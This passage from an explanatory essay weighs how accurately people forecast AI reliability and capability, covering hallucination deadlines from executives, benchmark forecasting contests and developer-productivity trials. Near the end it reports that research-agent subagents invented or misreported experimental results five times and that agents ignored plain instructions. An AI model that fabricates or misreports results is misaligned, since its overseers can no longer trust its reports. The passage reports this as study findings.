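where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90 percent confident in something that fails scores 0.81. Saying 50 percent costs 0.25 whatever happens, while 90 percent confidence in something that comes true costs only 0.01. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used Brier scores to compare AI models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

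One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because an event with a 90 percent chance still fails to happen one time in ten. The average score over many predictions is more informative. If nine out of ten predictions made with 90 percent confidence come true, the average is 0.09. If only five do, it is 0.41, and the forecaster would have done better by saying 50 percent every time. Exaggeration also makes the expected score worse. An engineer who thinks the next model has a 70 percent chance of fixing a fault can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70 percent and 0.25 by saying 90 percent.

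Most public promises about AI are too vague to score. In July 2023, Bill Gates was optimistic that "over time" people could teach AI models to distinguish fact from fiction, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2023), but he gave no probability or date.

A prediction that a problem will be fixed by a certain date can be tested only if people agree on what counts as a fix, since a model could meet one standard and fail another. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosted the question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Traders at one point put the chance at 8 percent, but the question's creator planned to judge the outcome personally. In the discussion of a later question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, one trader asked whether the problem would count as fixed if only experts could still provoke false statements,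 if a model still made mistakes but flagged its uncertainty well, or if a model was about as dependable as a search engine.

### Deadlines for ending hallucination

These executives gave at least a rough date, or said that the problem was already over:

| Speaker and date | Prediction or claim | Measure it implied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI, June 2023 | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | Wrong at most 20% of the time, by a critic's account | Missed on hard factual questions; unclear on everyday ones |
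| Sam Altman, OpenAI, June 2023 | A "much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years | People would no longer talk about the problem | Models improved, but people were still talking about it |
| Raza Habib, Humanloop, April 2024 | Solved "within a year" | Models' confidence would match their accuracy | Missed; calibration improved later |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, November 2024 | Trustworthy answers are "several years away" | Users could largely trust an answer without judging it themselves | Too early to score |
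| Jensen Huang, February 2026 | AI is "no longer hallucinating" | No false statements | Untrue when he said it |

Suleyman made his prediction in a post on X, which Crovitz quotes in *AI gets accurate*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet him $25,000 that he was wrong. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20 percent of the time. This figure comes from an opponent, but it makes the prediction easier to check. At the end of 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. They would have done much better on everyday questions, and Suleyman hadn't said which kind he meant. He would also have needed a rule for counting refusals, since a model could avoid all errors by declining every question.

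Crovitz predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. Almost any improvement would count as a beginning, so the prediction was hard to get wrong. He expected companies and governments that pay for AI to force a fix by insisting on accuracy. He had a commercial interest in that demand, because he was co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses ratings of news sources to Microsoft for its chatbot.

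Altman was answering Ganesh Bagler, a professor in Delhi who feared that a chatbot might invent ingredients in a recipe. The two years he predicted ended in June 2025. That month, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that invented answers kept embarrassing users and that AI companies were putting speed and scale ahead of fixing them. So his prediction that "we won't still talk about these" was wrong. He also predicted a "much, much better place", which is too vague to test. O'Brien described the answer as optimism and not quite a commitment, and Altman told the same audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did.

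Royle (2024) reports Habib's technical reason for his deadline in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. Habib said that before developers train a model on human preferences, its confidence corresponds well to whether its answers are true. The later training undoes this, he said, so developers only have to find a way to preserve it. A year after his prediction, OpenAI released o4-mini, which still guessed at nearly every question on SimpleQA. The company's gpt-5-thinking-mini, released a few months later, made far fewer false statements because it declined to answer more often. Habib was more accurate about the cause of the problem than about the timing of a solution, and the improvement took targeted work.

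In March 2024, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called hallucination solvable if AI researched a question before answering, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). In November he was more cautious and said a solution was several years away, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. A few weeks earlier, Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had said of the same generation of models that the problem had "pretty much been solved", according to Slashdot's *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO*.

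Fifteen months later, Huang told CNBC that AI was no longer hallucinating. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* conceded that he may have meant that it happened much less often. This seems likely, because within two weeks the television presenter Jim Cramer said Huang had told him that AI was about 90 percent correct (Mishra, *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location*, 2026). Huang, whose company sells the chips for AI infrastructure, also called AI "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history" in the CNBC interview (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Nvidia CEO Huang*, 2026).

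### Sceptics who doubted that AI would improve

Some of the best-known doubts about AI's capabilities failed faster than the executives' promises about reliability did:

| Doubt | Measure it implied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, March 2022: "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | Progress would stall soon | Failed within months on mathematics and exam questions |
| A critic of the MATH benchmark, around its release in 2021: the problems are too hard to be a useful test | Scores would stay very low | Best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% by June 2022 |
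| Generalist forecasters, mid-2022: a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be at most 55% | Stated directly | 69.6% by June 2023 |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026: AI will not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year | Stated directly | Apparently failed by the summer, with some ambiguity |

Marcus's article was about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which underlies all of today's leading models. He quoted its central paragraphs in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). In them, he had argued that scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that these laws "might not hold forever". Neither claim had a deadline, and the second could hardly be wrong. The original article's title was a much bolder claim, and Altman and others publicly ridiculed it.

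Three months later, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems where the previous best score was about 7 percent. Minerva was a deep learning system, so the title was wrong. The narrower argument held up better, because the model's developers had given it extra training on mathematical text instead of relying on size alone.

By 2025, Marcus was arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI and that the newest systems still made things up. He accepted that giving models more computing power when they answer would help with mathematics and programming, where developers can produce large amounts of checked training data, but doubted that it would work as well on open-ended problems. He had also correctly predicted, with high confidence, that AGI would not arrive in 2025, while Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by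 around the end of that year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus admits he was "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round.

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were proving dozens of specialised theorems, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. These proofs count against one of the stronger doubts about reliability. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had told O'Brien in 2023 that when a language model's text is correct, "that is by chance". But the successes alone do not show how often the models produce bad proofs.

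Bender also said that hallucination "isn't fixable", and expected the remaining mistakes to be in obscure places where readers are less likely to notice them. The first claim has no deadline, so only a complete fix could prove it wrong. The second would be more useful to funders, because companies face little pressure to fix mistakes that customers don't notice.

Even people who expect rapid progress can underestimate it. Planned Obsolescence reports that its author's January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low by early March. The doubt about mathematics journals lasted only until the summer.

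### Bowman's warning about understating progress

In the same month as Marcus's article, Samuel Bowman of New York University revised a paper on underclaiming, his term for the opposite of hype. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* argued that researchers were making current systems look weaker than they were, often by citing the failures of old models.

In 2017, Jia and Liang altered reading comprehension questions in ways that fooled AI systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on one altered set. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that set, halving the error rate. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in "current deep learning systems".

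Bowman also took a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and the median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Readers who compared recent successes with recently published failures were therefore comparing different generations of models. Some tests also keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model scores zero however good it is.

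He thought underclaiming could harm efforts to make AI safer. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about harm. A field that exaggerates old faults may also waste time on problems that current models no longer have. For example, an applicant for a verification grant may demonstrate a fault in a three-year-old model, only for the grantmaker to try the same request on a current model and see it succeed.

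Bowman had high expectations of AI's capabilities but did not conclude that progress would make it reliable. He saw no reason to think that larger scale would satisfactorily resolve models' biases over race and gender, and he expected more capable systems to increase both the benefits and the harms.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Famous quotations leave out predictions that attracted no attention. A forecasting contest avoids this problem because the organiser chooses the questions in advance and keeps every answer. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned one on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Three benchmarks measured capability, and the fourth measured robust accuracy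 on CIFAR-10, which is the share of small images a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has slightly altered them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU (exams from school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
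| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

All three capability scores were higher than forecast, and the robustness score was lower. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged.

But the errors differed greatly in size. The results for MATH and MMLU were above the ranges that forecasters had considered 90 percent likely, whereas the robustness result was slightly lower than they expected but within its range. The robustness benchmark, CIFAR-10, also tests image classifiers against one kind of attack, which is very different from testing whether an agent will delete a database.

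Even the largest error depended on timing, because Minerva's result appeared on the day the forecasts closed. Had they closed a day earlier, the best MATH score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. But timing doesn't fully explain the surprise. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

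The next year's forecasts were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported scores of 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. His forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were well calibrated on both, but Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. In a separate tournament, AI experts seemed to do better than superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other subjects. Steinhardt thought small rewards and having to state numbers had helped the experts, because experts had been too doubtful in casual conversation the year before. His 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so it doesn't show whether robustness kept falling short of forecasts.

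He also checked whether his reasons had been right. He estimated that about 11 points of the year's gain on MATH came from a larger, better-trained model with more data, and about 8 from training it on step-by-step solutions, so a forecaster who considered only scale would have missed much of the improvement.

By 2025, forecasts of capability were no longer consistently too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and about 7 points too high on a programming test. One participant overestimated results on nearly every benchmark but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

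The forecast for FrontierMath was close, but the best score rose sharply while the survey was open. It was 2 percent at the start, and then OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that by the end of 2024, this score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts. None of the survey's five benchmarks measured reliability separately from success, so the survey can't show whether forecasters had also become better at predicting reliability.

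### Expectations recorded before experiments

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even while using it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

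METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. AI now appeared to cut task time by about 18 percent for developers from the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits, although both margins of error included the possibility of no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because many developers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original slowdown is therefore no guide to current tools, but the first trial still shows that developers can be wrong about AI's effect even after finishing the work. Speed and reliability are different, but an engineer's impression that a new model makes fewer mistakes deserves similar caution.

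In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators on the study who had not seen the questions estimated how well the agents would do.

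The median forecast was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and the most confident, from one collaborator, was 95 percent. The reviewers rejected both papers, so for each paper the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 and the most confident one about 0.90. Ten of the twelve forecasters correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and ignored instructions about how long to explore.

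However, the collaborators were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. Six expected the agents to invent results. Subagents, which the main agents directed, did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft.

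These errors include underestimates of reliability as well as of capability. The agents were better than many collaborators expected at recovering from software errors and catching false results, which are both parts of reliability, but they still failed to follow page limits and other plain instructions. With only two papers, the experiment can't establish how well calibrated the collaborators were. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit.

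### Which way the errors ran

People have been too optimistic about how soon hallucination would end and have underestimated how quickly capability would grow. The evidence for the underestimate is stronger because Steinhardt's contest recorded numerical predictions from a large sample of forecasters before the outcomes were known. The underestimate was worst in 2021 and 2022, and by 2025 forecasters were making errors in both directions. Some people, including Musk, were also much too optimistic about capability.

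Most of the evidence that people were too optimistic about reliability comes from predictions by a few executives about the same fault in roughly the same years. These predictions could easily all fail for the same reason, so several missed deadlines are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Results on the only reliability benchmark in the forecasting contest fell a few points short of the forecast, which only weakly supports a general pattern of over-optimism.

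The case is weaker still because people remember predictions selectively. Journalists and critics have good reason to repeat a confident promise after it fails, but a cautious prediction that comes true rarely makes headlines. Marcus's claim about a "wall" is much better known than his correct prediction about AGI in 2025. Quotations can also become less accurate with repetition, as when people remember Altman's forecast of great improvement as a promise that hallucination would disappear. Nobody can calculate a typical error from such a collection, because the number of missing predictions is unknown.

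A fairer test would start with every dated prediction about AI reliability in a fixed set of sources, such as a year of company earnings calls and conference talks. One group of researchers would define what each prediction meant without knowing the outcome, and another would check the results. The researchers could then separate predictions that were wrong about the cause from those that were only early, like Habib's. Even a prediction that was only early can seriously mislead a funder, because *d* is the chance that a fix arrives before the harm.
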